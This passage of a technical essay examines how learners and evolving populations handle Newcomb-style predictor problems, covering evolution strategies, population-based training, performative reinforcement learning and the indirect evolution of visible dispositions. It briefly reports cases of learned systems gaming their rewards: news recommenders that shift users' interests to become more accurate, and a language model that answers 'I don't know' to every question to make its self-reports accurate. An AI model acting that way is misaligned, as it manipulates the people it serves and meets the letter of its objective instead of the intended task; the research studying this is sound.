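With payoffs of 10 and 5, the same calculation gives 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, which is half the slope of J. The slope is the sum of the effects of changing the real choice and the simulated one, while the causal agent averages them, so both calculations always lead to the same action here.

Philosophers disagree about how the agent should assign these probabilities when the predictor is less accurate, as they do about the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a person wakes either once or twice without remembering any earlier waking. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent with probability 0.6 and otherwise flips a coin to decide whether to fill the box, which makes it 80 per cent accurate. "Halfers" would keep the probability of a simulation at 0.6 and split it evenly between the simulated and the real agent. "Thirders" count the expected number of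 agents in each position, which is 0.6 simulated for every 1 real.

| | Probability of being simulated | Expected gain from one-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer | 0.3 | 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5 |
| Thirder | 0.375 | 0.375 × 10 − 0.625 × 5 = +0.625 |

One-boxing has the higher J at this accuracy, so only the thirder reaches the best policy. In 1997, the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed that when every other decision-maker is an exact copy of the agent, a causal agent that counts as the thirder does and expects to follow the best policy never has a reason to depart from it. Cooper and colleagues asked whether this result extends to predictors and other parties that respond to the policy in more complicated ways, and developed four approaches.

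The most direct way is to write the predictor's response as a function of a fixed number of independent samples from the policy. This is possible exactly when the response is a polynomial in the action probabilities that can be written without negative coefficients. The majority-of-three predictor meets this condition, but a predictor that fills the box with probability 4p(1 − p) does not. That predictor must leave the box empty if the agent always two-boxes, so it must leave it empty whenever all its samples are two-boxing. But at p = 1/2 the box must always be full, even though any finite set of samples might all be two-boxing.

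If the response is merely continuous, taking more samples can approximate it more closely. The best policies in each approximate problem are compatible with causal decision theory in that problem, and they approach the best policies in the original problem as the number of samples grows. Policies that aren't the best in the original problem can also be limits of compatible ones if the approximations are strange enough.

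Another approach matches only the effect of small changes to the policy the agent expects to follow. The number and kind of simulations can then vary between policies, and the response only needs to be differentiable.

The last approach, which Cooper and colleagues call Generalised Generalised Thirding, uses no simulations. The agent assigns itself some probability of being each party whose behaviour depends on its policy. This probability is proportional to how often that party is expected to act, multiplied by a weight for how strongly it responds to the policy. The approach again requires a differentiable response, and is closer to the performative policy gradient because it uses the response's derivative.

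A variant of the story of Dorothea and Theodora shows how it works. Dorothea takes medication that makes her choose at random one time in five, so she cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. Theodora cooperates both times she wakes with that same probability, which means that her chance of cooperating on each waking is its square root. No finite set of samples can reproduce a square root. With suitable weights, Dorothea gives herself a probability of 1/6 of being Dorothea and 5/6 of being Theodora. Cooperating costs 2 in the first case and gains an average of 0.6 in the second, so its expected gain is

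5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6

This is positive for every p, and always cooperating is indeed the best policy.

Cooper and colleagues proved that, for every approach except the one based on limits, a policy is compatible with causal decision theory exactly when no small shift towards any action would raise J. The best policies always pass this test, but bad ones can pass too. In the original version of the story, three policies pass: the best policy, the policy of always defecting, and the mixture with the lowest J. Believing that she may be a simulation therefore allows Dorothea to choose the best policy but does not ensure that she will.

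The match also fails when the predictor's response jumps. The demon poisons the wine if the agent has any chance of drinking it, so the best policy is never to drink. A causal agent that follows this policy considers changing one decision at a time. If it is the real agent, the wine is good and drinking gains 1. If it is inside the demon's prediction, choosing to drink causes the demon to poison the wine, but nothing is lost because the real agent still won't drink it. The agent is harmed only if both decisions change together. Cooper and colleagues proved that no reasonable theory of where the agent might be can make the best policy compatible in every such problem. By "reasonable" they mean that the agent gives some weight to being any exact copy that might exist, and none to situations that never arise.

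They also assume that the agent and the other parties randomise independently, and they show that the results can fail otherwise. A shared random seed would violate this assumption.

Another difficulty arises when the agent can tell that it isn't the other party. If twins in a prisoner's dilemma wear different-coloured shoes, each can look down and rule out being the other. Causal decision theory may then no longer support the best policy, even though the twins still make the same choices. Cooper and colleagues therefore allow an agent to identify with anything whose behaviour depends on its policy, whether or not the two have the same observations. Someone can accept the mathematics but reject this step, and so still two-box.

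The results also depend on what "best policy" means. Cooper and colleagues calculate J from what each policy would indicate about the predictor's response. If the predictor based its forecast on the agent's DNA at birth, a commitment made later could not cause the box to be full. A causal agent choosing a policy then would still two-box, unless it thought it might be part of the prediction.

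## Do evolution strategies judge the whole policy?

A policy-gradient method needs extra information about the predictor to recover the predictor term, but an evolution strategy needs only total rewards. The evolution strategy tries many slightly different policies. If the predictor reads each one before filling the box, each policy's reward includes the effect of the predictor's response.

Nakashima and Kobayashi (2024), in *Ancestral Reinforcement Learning*, set out the algorithm for a master policy with parameters θ. In each round, the search

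- makes N copies of the policy and adds random noise σε to the parameters of each, where ε comes from a standard normal distribution
- runs every copy and records its total reward R
- averages Rε/σ over the copies and moves θ by η times the result.

Here σ is the size of the noise, not the logistic function. With enough copies, the average approaches

(1/σ) E[J(θ + σε) ε]

This is the exact gradient of a smoothed objective, E[J(θ + σε)], which is the average return of the policies around θ. Each copy has parameters x = θ + σε. The probability of drawing x depends on θ, and the derivative of its logarithm with respect to θ, called the score, is ε/σ. The estimator is therefore the return times the score, as in REINFORCE, but the random draw is a set of parameters instead of an action.

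REINFORCE assumes that the average reward of an action does not depend on θ, which is false when a predictor reads the policy. An evolution strategy assumes that the average reward of a copy does not depend on θ. This is true if the predictor reads the copy itself, because the copy would earn the same average reward whatever the master policy's parameters were. In that case, the search needs no model of the predictor.

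### One update in Newcomb's problem

Suppose that the master policy one-boxes half the time (θ = 0), the noise scale σ is 1, and the search makes four copies. The third column gives their average rewards when the predictor reads each copy separately:

| Noise ε | Probability of one-boxing | Reward if the predictor reads this copy | Reward if the predictor reads the master policy |
|---|---|---|---|
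| +1.2 | 0.77 | 8.84 | 6.16 |
| +0.3 | 0.57 | 7.87 | 7.13 |
| −0.4 | 0.40 | 7.01 | 7.99 |
| −1.1 | 0.25 | 6.25 | 8.75 |

The copies that one-box more earn more. Weighting each ε by the reward in the third column and averaging gives +0.82, so a step with η = 1 raises p from 0.50 to about 0.70 and the average reward from 7.5 to about 8.5. An infinite population would give +1.03, which is a little below the true gradient of 1.25 because J flattens on both sides of θ = 0 and the estimate averages over those flatter parts.

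The fourth column shows the same four copies when the predictor reads only the master policy. The box is then full half the time for every copy, so the copies that two-box more earn more. The update is −0.82, towards two-boxing.

### What the copies share

An evolution strategy recovers the predictor term only if the predictor responds to each copy of the policy separately. If the predictor reads an older checkpoint, every copy has the same chance of a full box, and one-boxing gets a credit of −5 per unit of p.

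A predictor that reads the population's average policy gives almost the same result. A copy that one-boxes more raises the average a little, but all the copies share the benefit. The higher average adds only 10/N per unit of p to its own reward, so with 30 copies the credit for one-boxing is about −4.7. Most implementations also subtract the population's mean reward, which removes this small benefit from the comparison.

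If the predictor reads each copy separately in a fraction w of rounds and the average policy in the rest, the credit in a large population is 10w − 5, so the search learns to one-box only if w is above one half.

In these cases, as in the earlier policy-gradient results, a method credits a dependence only if the dependence varies with whatever distinguishes the samples being compared.

| What the search compares | What the predictor reads | Does the forecast vary with what is compared? | What the agent learns |
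|---|---|---|---|
| Actions from one policy | That policy | No | Two-boxing |
| Actions from one policy | The action drawn | Yes | One-boxing |
| Perturbed policies | Each perturbed policy | Yes | One-boxing |
| Perturbed policies | Their average, or an old checkpoint | No, or hardly | Two-boxing |

It is not enough for the forecast to vary from sample to sample. With REINFORCE it does so too, but independently of the action.

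The algorithms surveyed in *Combining Evolution and Deep Reinforcement Learning for Policy Search* (Sigaud, 2022) usually meet the condition. Each agent interacts alone with its own copy of the environment, and the search scores it on whole trajectories. If that copy includes a predictor that reads the agent, the score is the agent's J. Some of these algorithms also train an agent by policy gradient and add it to the population. In the Newcomb problem, policy gradient would push that agent towards two-boxing, so it would score poorly and selection would discard it.

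But several algorithms in the survey save time by using a critic to estimate a new agent's score without running it. In a predictor environment, this could undo the advantage. The critic learns from rewards that earlier agents received, so it may credit a new two-boxing agent with boxes that the predictor filled for its one-boxing ancestors.

### Learners that exploited their influence on future data

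Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found that adding a population to a short-sighted learner could change what it learned. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* studies algorithms that change their own future data. A news recommender, for example, can improve its accuracy by predicting its users better or by making them more predictable. The researchers wanted learners to ignore the second method and built small tests to check whether they did.

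In one test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action:

| | Cooperated last round | Defected last round |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate now | 0 | −1 |
| Defect now | 1/2 | −1/2 |

Apart from a constant, this is a Newcomb problem with 1 in the opaque box, 1/2 in the transparent box and a predictor that copies the agent's last action. The learners used REINFORCE with a discount factor of zero, so their updates counted only the current round's reward. On their own, they almost always learned to defect.

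Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth at regular intervals. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Many learners now cooperated, especially in large populations with short intervals.

This happened even when the interval was a single round and selection used only that round's reward, so a longer time horizon can't explain it. Krueger and colleagues suggested that selection was acting on a correlation between a learner's current policy and its previous action. A learner whose current policy usually cooperates probably cooperated in the previous round too. Steady cooperators therefore get 0 in each round and steady defectors get −1/2, so selection copies the cooperators.

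A control experiment supported this explanation. When REINFORCE replaced population-based training in the outer loop, cooperation appeared only with intervals longer than one round. A Q-learner with a discount factor of zero and no population also kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs, because its policy rarely changed and so its current action was a good guide to its last one. This does not contradict the theorem of Bell and colleagues, which covers learners whose exploration dies away, because the Q-learner explored 10 per cent of the time throughout.

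The researchers' remedy, "context swapping", moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then goes to whichever learner comes next. Two learners that inherit the same history differ only in their current action, and the defector gets 1/2 more. Swapping brought cooperation close to its original level, though cooperation still reached 20 per cent with ten learners and an interval of one round. Swapping keeps the dependence in the environment but stops it from varying with the policies being compared.

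They also simulated a news recommender whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but users' interests also shifted faster and further. Context swapping did not work well in this environment.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) reused this recommender and tried another remedy. In one version, the outer loop scored each recommender as though users' interests had stayed at their starting values, which amounts to deliberately deleting the predictor term. This version reduced the change in users' interests and added less than 15 per cent to training time, but the paper warns that removing the incentive is not enough to ensure safety.

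Copying the most successful policies also differs from following the gradient of J. Nakashima and Kobayashi analyse a search in which a policy's chance of being copied is proportional to exp(βR), where R is its reward in one run and β sets the strength of selection. In a large population without mutation, the policy that takes over is the one with the highest value of

(1/β) log E[exp(βR)]

This approaches J only as β approaches zero. Stronger selection (a larger β) favours policies that occasionally earn a very high reward. In the Newcomb problem, if the predictor draws one sample from each policy, the winning policy one-boxes about 98 per cent of the time when β = 0.1 but only about half the time when β = 1. With β = 1, a reward of 15 counts for about 148 times as much as a reward of 10, and only a mixed policy can earn 15.

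### Smoothing over a threshold

The threshold predictor fills the box whenever p is at least 1/2, which is the same as θ being at least 0. Exact gradient ascent can't detect this jump, but an evolution strategy can, because the chance that a copy lands above the threshold rises smoothly with θ. The smoothed gradient is

(10/σ) φ(θ/σ) − 5 E[p′(θ + σε)]

where φ is the standard normal density and p′ is the slope of the logistic function. The first term is the gain from getting more copies over the threshold, and the second is the loss from taking the transparent box less often. At θ = 0 with σ = 1, the two terms are 3.99 and 1.03, so the gradient is about +2.96.

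The search then stops at θ ≈ 1.95, where the policy one-boxes about 88 per cent of the time. The best policy would one-box only half the time, but half of its perturbed copies would fall below the threshold and lose the 10, compared with about one in forty at θ ≈ 1.95.

Reducing the noise moves the stopping point closer to the best policy but also makes the threshold harder to find:

| Noise scale σ | Gradient at θ = 0 | Where the search stops (p) | J at that point | Starting p below which it ends in two-boxing |
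|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.96 | 0.88 | 10.6 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | +6.8 | 0.74 | 11.3 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | +38.6 | 0.57 | 12.2 | 0.43 |

A programmer could therefore start with a large σ to find the threshold and then reduce it to approach the maximum of 12.5.

Smoothing also shrinks the range of starting values of p that lead to two-boxing under the majority-of-three predictor. Exact gradient ascent ends in two-boxing if p starts below about 0.09, but with σ = 1 that threshold falls to about 0.035. Smoothing does not help under Nozick's rule if every copy has a softmax policy, because every copy then randomises and finds the box empty.

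The preference for policies with a safety margin also appears in ordinary problems. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2018 comparison between an evolution strategy and a method that estimates the gradient for a single policy. The evolution strategy's neural networks tolerated parameter changes better because it had optimised the average reward of a population of policies.

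### What the evaluations cost

Evolution strategies can need a very large number of evaluations. Suppose each copy plays the Newcomb problem once against a predictor that draws one sample from that copy, and the search subtracts the average reward of 7.5. At θ = 0 with σ = 1, the search needs about 1,800 copies to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the gradient. With σ = 0.1 it needs about 200,000, because the policies differ less while their rewards are just as noisy. Scoring the predictor's own samples would achieve the same relative accuracy in about 100 rounds.

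The number of parameters also affects how noisy the estimate is, because the search perturbs all of them at once and the estimate for each one picks up noise from the effects of the others. In the simplest case, where only one of d parameters affects the reward, the total squared error of the estimate grows in proportion to d. According to Qiu and colleagues, earlier implementations used populations of 10,000 or more for networks with at most a few million parameters.

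In a predictor environment, every evaluation also needs a fresh prediction. This may be easy if the predictor is a program that runs the agent's code. But in the self-driving car example, each perturbed driving style would have to stay common on the roads until other drivers learned to expect it. If a company instead tested all the styles on the same roads in the same month, the other drivers would respond to the average style. The test would then favour careful driving even if a fully careful fleet did worse.

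### Chen and Huang's zeroth-order method

Ziyi Chen and Heng Huang used the same principle in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*. A "zeroth-order" method is one that uses only the values of a function and not its derivatives. Theirs perturbs the action probabilities directly instead of perturbing the parameters. It picks random directions u that keep the probabilities in each state adding up to 1, and tries a small step δ both ways along each of them. The estimated gradient is

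[|S|(|A| − 1) / (2Nδ)] Σ [V(π + δu) − V(π − δu)] u

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, N is the number of directions, and V(π) is J(π) plus any regulariser.

The Newcomb problem has only one such direction, which moves probability between the two actions. Without a regulariser, the estimate is +2.5 for one-boxing and −2.5 for two-boxing. The difference, 5, is the slope of J as probability moves from two-boxing to one-boxing.

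The algorithm updates the policy with a Frank–Wolfe step. In each state, it finds the action with the largest estimated gradient and moves the policy a fixed fraction of the way towards almost always taking that action. It keeps every action's probability above a small minimum so that the perturbed policies remain valid.

Chen and Huang proved that the algorithm comes within ε of the performatively optimal policy, with high probability, after a number of evaluations that grows roughly as 1/ε⁴. The proof requires that

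- rewards and transition probabilities change smoothly with the policy
- the agent visits every state with at least some minimum frequency, whatever its policy
- the objective includes an entropy bonus that is large compared with the environment's response.

The third condition is very strict. For the Newcomb problem with payoffs of 10 and 5 and a discount factor close to zero, the formula requires an entropy weight τ of at least about 57. At that weight, the policy that maximises J plus the entropy bonus one-boxes only about 52 per cent of the time and earns about 7.6. So the guarantee applies to an objective that hardly distinguishes one-boxing from two-boxing. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary. J rises steadily with p in this problem, so following its gradient leads to one-boxing without any bonus.

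The algorithm was tested in a simulation with five states and four actions, where the reward for an action equals the probability that the policy takes it. The average reward would be the same if a predictor sampled an action from the policy and the agent earned 1 whenever its own action matched. Ignoring the entropy bonus, always taking the same action in a given state is therefore much better than choosing at random.

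The new algorithm and repeated retraining both started from a policy that chose evenly among the four actions. All actions are equally rewarding under that policy, and the entropy bonus favours an even mixture, so retraining never left it. The new algorithm improved the return with and without the bonus. It ran for 401 iterations and evaluated 2,000 policies in each, or about 800,000 in total, for a problem with only 20 state–action pairs.

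The simulation's entropy bonus is much too small to meet the conditions of the guarantee. The starting policy is also an unusual choice, because the four actions are interchangeable there and so the full gradient of J is zero too. The algorithm could leave that policy because its gradient estimate was not exactly zero and the length of a Frank–Wolfe step does not depend on the size of the gradient. The experiment shows that retraining can get stuck at a poor policy, but it is a weaker test of how well the new method follows the gradient.

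### Evolution strategies for language models

Qiu and colleagues used an evolution strategy with a population of only 30 to train models with billions of parameters, which researchers had long assumed could not be done. Their main test was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. On seven models from the Qwen and Llama families, the evolution strategy produced higher accuracy than both PPO and GRPO, a widely used group-relative method. It raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters from 10.0 to 60.5 per cent, while the best result from reinforcement learning was 32.5 per cent.

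One explanation for why such small populations can work, discussed in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), is that fine-tuning depends on relatively few directions in a parameter space with billions of dimensions. Small populations may not be enough for other kinds of training. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that training a model from scratch needed large ones, and developed a method in which every generated answer can come from a differently perturbed model. A predictor that reads the policy would then have to make a new prediction for every answer.

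Evolution strategies may also damage a model's other abilities. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reported more forgetting and larger parameter changes than with GRPO. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) objects that this result may reflect overfitting, because it came from one model, one training task with a small training set, and one held-out benchmark.

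None of these experiments tested a predictor environment. In Countdown, the reward for an expression depends on whether it reaches the target, not on how likely the model was to write it. The predictor term is therefore zero, and the results don't show whether evolution strategies would recover it. The same is true of the mathematical reasoning benchmarks in *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), which measures how many problems a model can solve when it has several attempts.

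The closest case is *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked models trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, asked whether they knew the answers. Each perturbed model earned one point for a correct answer and one for accurately reporting whether it knew, which in effect meant predicting its own behaviour.

Park and colleagues' main measure, d′, shows how well a model's reports separate its right answers from its wrong ones, with 0 meaning no better than chance. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.93 with the evolution strategy, 0.70 with GRPO and 0.31 with PPO. They attribute the evolution strategy's advantage to judging the model's behaviour across both conversations together. But the reward for any given pair of answers is fixed, so a policy-gradient method could also get the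 full gradient by applying the joint reward to both answers. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the predictor term.

They also trained a model only on the accuracy of its reports. It learned to reply "I don't know" to every trivia question, which made its own behaviour easy to predict. Like the recommenders that changed their users' interests, it improved its forecasts by changing what it was forecasting. Qiu and colleagues had found evolution strategies less prone than reinforcement learning to exploit flaws in a reward, but this case shows that evolution strategies can still do so.

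In the Countdown experiments, Qiu and colleagues evaluated each perturbed model with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word. In Newcomb's problem, every copy would then either always one-box or always two-box. The search would learn to one-box even under Nozick's rule, because no copy would randomise. But it would learn nothing in Death in Damascus, because every copy would go to a predictable city and die.

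The twin prisoner's dilemmas in which Kimi learned to defect would be a direct test. In the simpler games, if each perturbed model played only against copies of itself, its average score would equal its probability of cooperating, so an evolution strategy would favour cooperation. If the perturbed models played against one another instead, each would lose 1 point by cooperating and the others would get the benefit, so the same algorithm would favour defection.

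## When does selection favour dispositions that others can read?

An evolution strategy learns to one-box if the predictor reads each perturbed policy separately. Selection among people or animals can meet the same condition if individuals respond to their partner's type. Economists have studied this kind of selection since the early 1990s, mostly in games where two players each try to read the other.

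Their main method is the *indirect evolutionary approach*, which the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992. Individuals act on their preferences, their actions earn material payoffs such as food or money, and the preferences of those who earn more become more common. A preference spreads or dies out because of the behaviour it causes, including how other people act when they notice it.

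Suppose one person proposes how to split ten coins and another accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about coins accepts an offer of one, while a responder who resents unfair splits rejects anything below four. If proposers can see the resentment, they offer four, and the resentful responder earns more. If they can't see it and offer everyone one coin, the resentful responder gets nothing. Resentment can only lose coins once the offer is fixed, so it helps the responder only by changing the offer, much as one-boxing helps only by changing the forecast.

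Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, describe this commitment advantage as the typical explanation for preferences that depart from material self-interest, such as altruism and spite. Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, applied the method to people who retaliate when it is too late to prevent the damage, and found that mutants with an incentive to retaliate reproduced more successfully. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (2007) uses a more general version of this method to study how overconfidence could evolve.

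### Albert and Heiner's Newcomb model

*An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem* (Albert and Heiner, 2001; journal version 2003) models two populations, predictors and predictees, who meet at random. The predictor observes the predictee's type and uses it to forecast the predictee's choice.

There are two types of predictee, who differ in how they calculate expected utility. One type follows the "Backtracking Principle" and takes its own predictability into account, so it one-boxes. The other follows the "Disconnection Principle" and ignores its predictability, so it two-boxes. With 10 in the opaque box and 5 in the transparent one, their payoffs are:

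| Predictee's type | Choice | Opaque box | Material payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | One box | Full | 10 |
| Disconnection | Both boxes | Empty | 5 |

Suppose each type reproduces in proportion to its payoff. The ratio of backtrackers to the other type then doubles every generation, so backtrackers rise from 10 per cent of the population to about 88 per cent in six generations. Albert and Heiner also showed that the result needs no unusual assumptions about causation, because the type exists before the forecast and influences both the forecast and the choice.

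The result depends on predictors seeing types. If they could not, the box would be full equally often for one-boxers and two-boxers, and two-boxers would always earn 5 more. If predictors misread the type with a fixed probability and fill the box according to what they see, one-boxers earn more when accuracy is above 0.75, the same threshold as for a noisy predictor that reads the policy.

Predictors who know how common each type is may not always follow the sign they observe. Suppose the sign is correct 90 per cent of the time and predictors want to be right as often as possible. While one-boxers make up between 10 and 90 per cent of the population, predictors do best to follow the sign. One-boxers then earn 9 on average and two-boxers earn 6, so one-boxing spreads. Above 90 per cent, an apparent two-boxer is more likely to be a misread one-boxer than a real two-boxer, so predictors fill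 every box and two-boxers earn 15 against 10. The population therefore settles at about 90 per cent one-boxers, unless it starts below 10 per cent, in which case predictors leave every box empty and two-boxing takes over.

Selection can also favour two-boxers if they earn more for some other reason. In *Poor one-boxers*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines an agent who faces a small Newcomb problem every day and also gets an ordinary payment of $100 or $1,000. Today's choice affects tomorrow's ordinary payment, but the agent cares only about today. On most days, an agent who follows evidential decision theory one-boxes and has $200, while one who follows causal decision theory two-boxes and has $1,010, so a process that copied the richer agents would copy the two-boxers.

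### Frank and Gauthier on visible commitment

The economist Robert Frank made a similar argument about honesty in his 1987 article "If *Homo Economicus* Could Choose His Own Utility Function ..." A conscience makes cheating unpleasant, so an honest person gives up some profitable chances to cheat. But if other people can recognise honesty, for example from blushing or other involuntary signs of emotion, they will choose honest partners for ventures where nobody could catch a cheat.

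An example shows why honest people and cheats might coexist. Suppose two honest partners get 4 each and two cheats get 2 each. When a cheat is paired with an honest person, the cheat gets 6 and the honest person gets 0. An honest person can give up 1 unit of payoff to inspect possible partners and be sure of finding an honest one, which leaves 3. Without inspecting, an honest person gets 4h on average, where h is the honest share of the population.

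It is therefore worth inspecting only if h is below 3/4. While honest people inspect, the cheats have to work with each other and get 2, so honesty spreads. Once h is above 3/4, honest people stop inspecting, and cheats earn more than honest people. The population settles near three honest people for every cheat.

The philosopher David Gauthier compared two dispositions in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). A *straightforward maximiser* always takes the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what others do. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with people it expects to cooperate, and otherwise defects. Gauthier asked which disposition a rational person would choose to have, but the payoffs also show which one selection would favour.

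We can calculate them with the twin prisoner's dilemma payoffs, where mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0. Let h be the share of constrained maximisers, g the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and e the chance that a straightforward maximiser exploits one. In all other cases, both players defect. The average payoffs are

Constrained maximiser: hg − (1 − h)e

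Straightforward maximiser: 2he

The constrained maximiser earns more when

g/e > 1 + 1/h

If half the population are constrained maximisers, successful recognition has to be more than three times as likely as exploitation. If only a tenth are, it has to be more than eleven times as likely. Even if almost everyone is constrained, the ratio has to be above two. A constrained maximiser therefore needs to be good at reading others as well as being readable.

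Frank and Gauthier both rely on lasting dispositions, but forecasting a particular choice can have a similar effect. *Rational Cooperation In One-Shot Simultaneous Pd-Situations* (Heiner and Schmidtchen, 1995) shows that when players can forecast each other's actual choices better than chance, conditional cooperation may be an equilibrium of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, alongside the equilibrium where both players always defect.

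### How much do others have to see?

*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) has the most general results on how observing preferences affects their evolution. In its model, randomly matched individuals play a two-person game, and each sees the other's preferences with some probability from zero to one. The players act on their preferences, but material payoffs decide which preferences spread.

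If players always see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, which here means that the population earns the highest possible average payoff. If they never see them, a stable outcome must be a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player could earn more by changing only their own action. In that case, every *strict* equilibrium, in which any such change would lower the player's payoff, is stable.

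The effect is easiest to see in the prisoner's dilemma and in the coordination game that pays 2 if both players pick a and 1 if both pick b:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| Players see each other's preferences | Only mutual cooperation can be stable | Only both picking a can be stable |
| Players see nothing | Mutual defection is stable | Both picking a and both picking b are stable |

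These two conditions correspond to the two ways of judging a policy in a predictor environment. When an agent plays against a copy of its own policy, the efficient outcome has the highest J, and a symmetric Nash equilibrium is a ratifiable policy. Selection therefore resembles a search over whole policies when preferences are visible and a comparison of actions when they are hidden.

An inefficient outcome is unstable when players can read each other's dispositions. Economists call the argument for this the "secret handshake", and Arthur Robson published it in 1990. Suppose everyone in the coordination game picks b. A mutant that picks b against ordinary players and a against other mutants earns 1 in ordinary matches, as everyone else does, and 2 against other mutants, so it spreads.

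Dekel and colleagues found that, for outcomes in which players don't randomise, these conclusions mostly still hold when observation is nearly perfect or nearly absent. The exception is that even a tiny chance of observation can make an inefficient strict equilibrium unstable. For example, if the same mutant sees its partner's preferences in one match out of a thousand, it can pick b in the other 999 and still gain whenever it recognises another mutant.

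That argument holds only if observation is reliable when it happens. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) shows that when signals carry almost no information, all strict equilibria are stable, however often players receive the signals. In the coordination game, a mutant who saw a faint hint of another mutant would still most likely be facing an ordinary player, against whom picking *a* would earn nothing.

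Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo found in 2001 that when preferences are hidden, selection in a large population with random matching favours people who care only about their own material payoff. Dekel and colleagues instead describe which behaviour is stable, since people with different preferences may behave identically. Both results imply defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Correlated pairing

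Cooperation can also spread when nobody can observe anything about a partner, if similar individuals tend to meet. To work out when this happens, biologists and economists often use the *replicator dynamics*, in which a type grows at a rate equal to its payoff advantage over the population average:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of type i, fᵢ is its average payoff, and f̄ is the average payoff of the whole population.

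Under random pairing, every type faces the same mix of partners. The philosopher Brian Skyrms examined the alternative in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994). If pairing is correlated, the average payoff of type i is

fᵢ = Σⱼ P(partner is j | own type is i) × payoff(i, j)

This has the same form as expected utility in evidential decision theory, with the individual's type in place of the agent's act. The individuals do not have to reason at all, because pairing alone produces the conditional probabilities. Selection can therefore favour an action that earns less against every possible partner.

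Consider a game where cooperating costs c and gives the partner b. Suppose that an individual meets its own type with probability r and otherwise meets someone at random. If x is the share of cooperators, the chance of meeting a cooperator is r + (1 − r)x for a cooperator and (1 − r)x for a defector. Their average payoffs are therefore

Cooperator: b[r + (1 − r)x] − c

Defector: b(1 − r)x

The difference is rb − c, so the replicator dynamics become

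dx/dt = x(1 − x)(rb − c)

Cooperation spreads when rb > c, however common it already is. Biologists call this condition Hamilton's rule. William Hamilton derived it in 1964 for relatives, with r as their relatedness.

The twin prisoner's dilemma has b = 2 and c = 1, so cooperation spreads only if r is above 1/2. When half the population cooperates, the payoffs are:

| Assortment r | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | What spreads |
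|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Defection |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | Defection |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Neither |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | Cooperation |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Cooperation |

With random pairing, the advantage of cooperating is −1, the same as the training signal that led Kimi to defect. With r = 1, every individual meets its own type and the advantage is +1, the slope of J. The Newcomb problem has b = 10 and c = 5, so the threshold is again 1/2. That was also the threshold for a policy-gradient learner whose predictor has the random seed in a fraction s of rounds, because a shared seed correlates choices just as assortment correlates partners.

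The simple rule depends on cooperation having the same cost and benefit whatever the partner does. If a lone defector gets 10 points instead of 2, the advantage of cooperating becomes

2r − 1 − 8(1 − r)x

With r = 0.75, cooperation then spreads only until a quarter of the population cooperates.

Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull asked in *Homo Moralis* (2013) what preferences selection would produce under correlated pairing if nobody could see anyone else's. They considered people who maximise

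(1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × the payoff if the partner acted the same way

The weight κ measures how much a person is guided by the Kantian question of what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Alger and Weibull proved that, under general conditions, a population with κ equal to the degree of assortment is stable, and that preferences leading to different behaviour are not stable. With random pairing, the stable κ is zero and people are selfish, which agrees with Ok and Vega-Redondo.

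In the game above, cooperating lowers a person's own payoff by c and changes the payoff under the moral test by b − c. The weighted sum is κb − c, so a person with κ = r cooperates exactly when rb > c. In the Newcomb problem, the same preferences would give a slope of −5 + 10κ, which is the action term plus κ times the predictor term. A partly moral agent therefore counts part of the predictor's response, and one-boxes if κ is above 1/2.

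### Mimics

The main objection to arguments from visible dispositions is that a type could show the signal without having the disposition. In Albert and Heiner's model, suppose a new type, the mimic, looks like a one-boxer but takes both boxes. Mimics earn 15 while real one-boxers earn 10, so mimics spread. Predictors that aim for accuracy keep filling the box for anyone who looks like a one-boxer until more than half of those who do are mimics. After that they leave it empty, so real one-boxers earn 0 while mimics earn 5, and one-boxing dies out.

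Mimicry fails if it costs enough or if predictors can detect it often enough. If producing the false signal costs k and a predictor sees through it with probability v, the mimic earns

15 − 10v − k

If 10v + k is above 5, this is less than the 10 that a one-boxer earns. Predictors would have to catch more than half of the mimics if the signal cost them nothing, and the signal would have to cost a mimic more than 5 if predictors caught none.

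Frank argued that some emotional signals are hard to fake. But the economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson pointed out in 2011 that these signals and their link to real feelings also evolved, and that there are many examples of mimicry in animals. A full explanation would have to let preferences, signals and the ability to read them evolve together.

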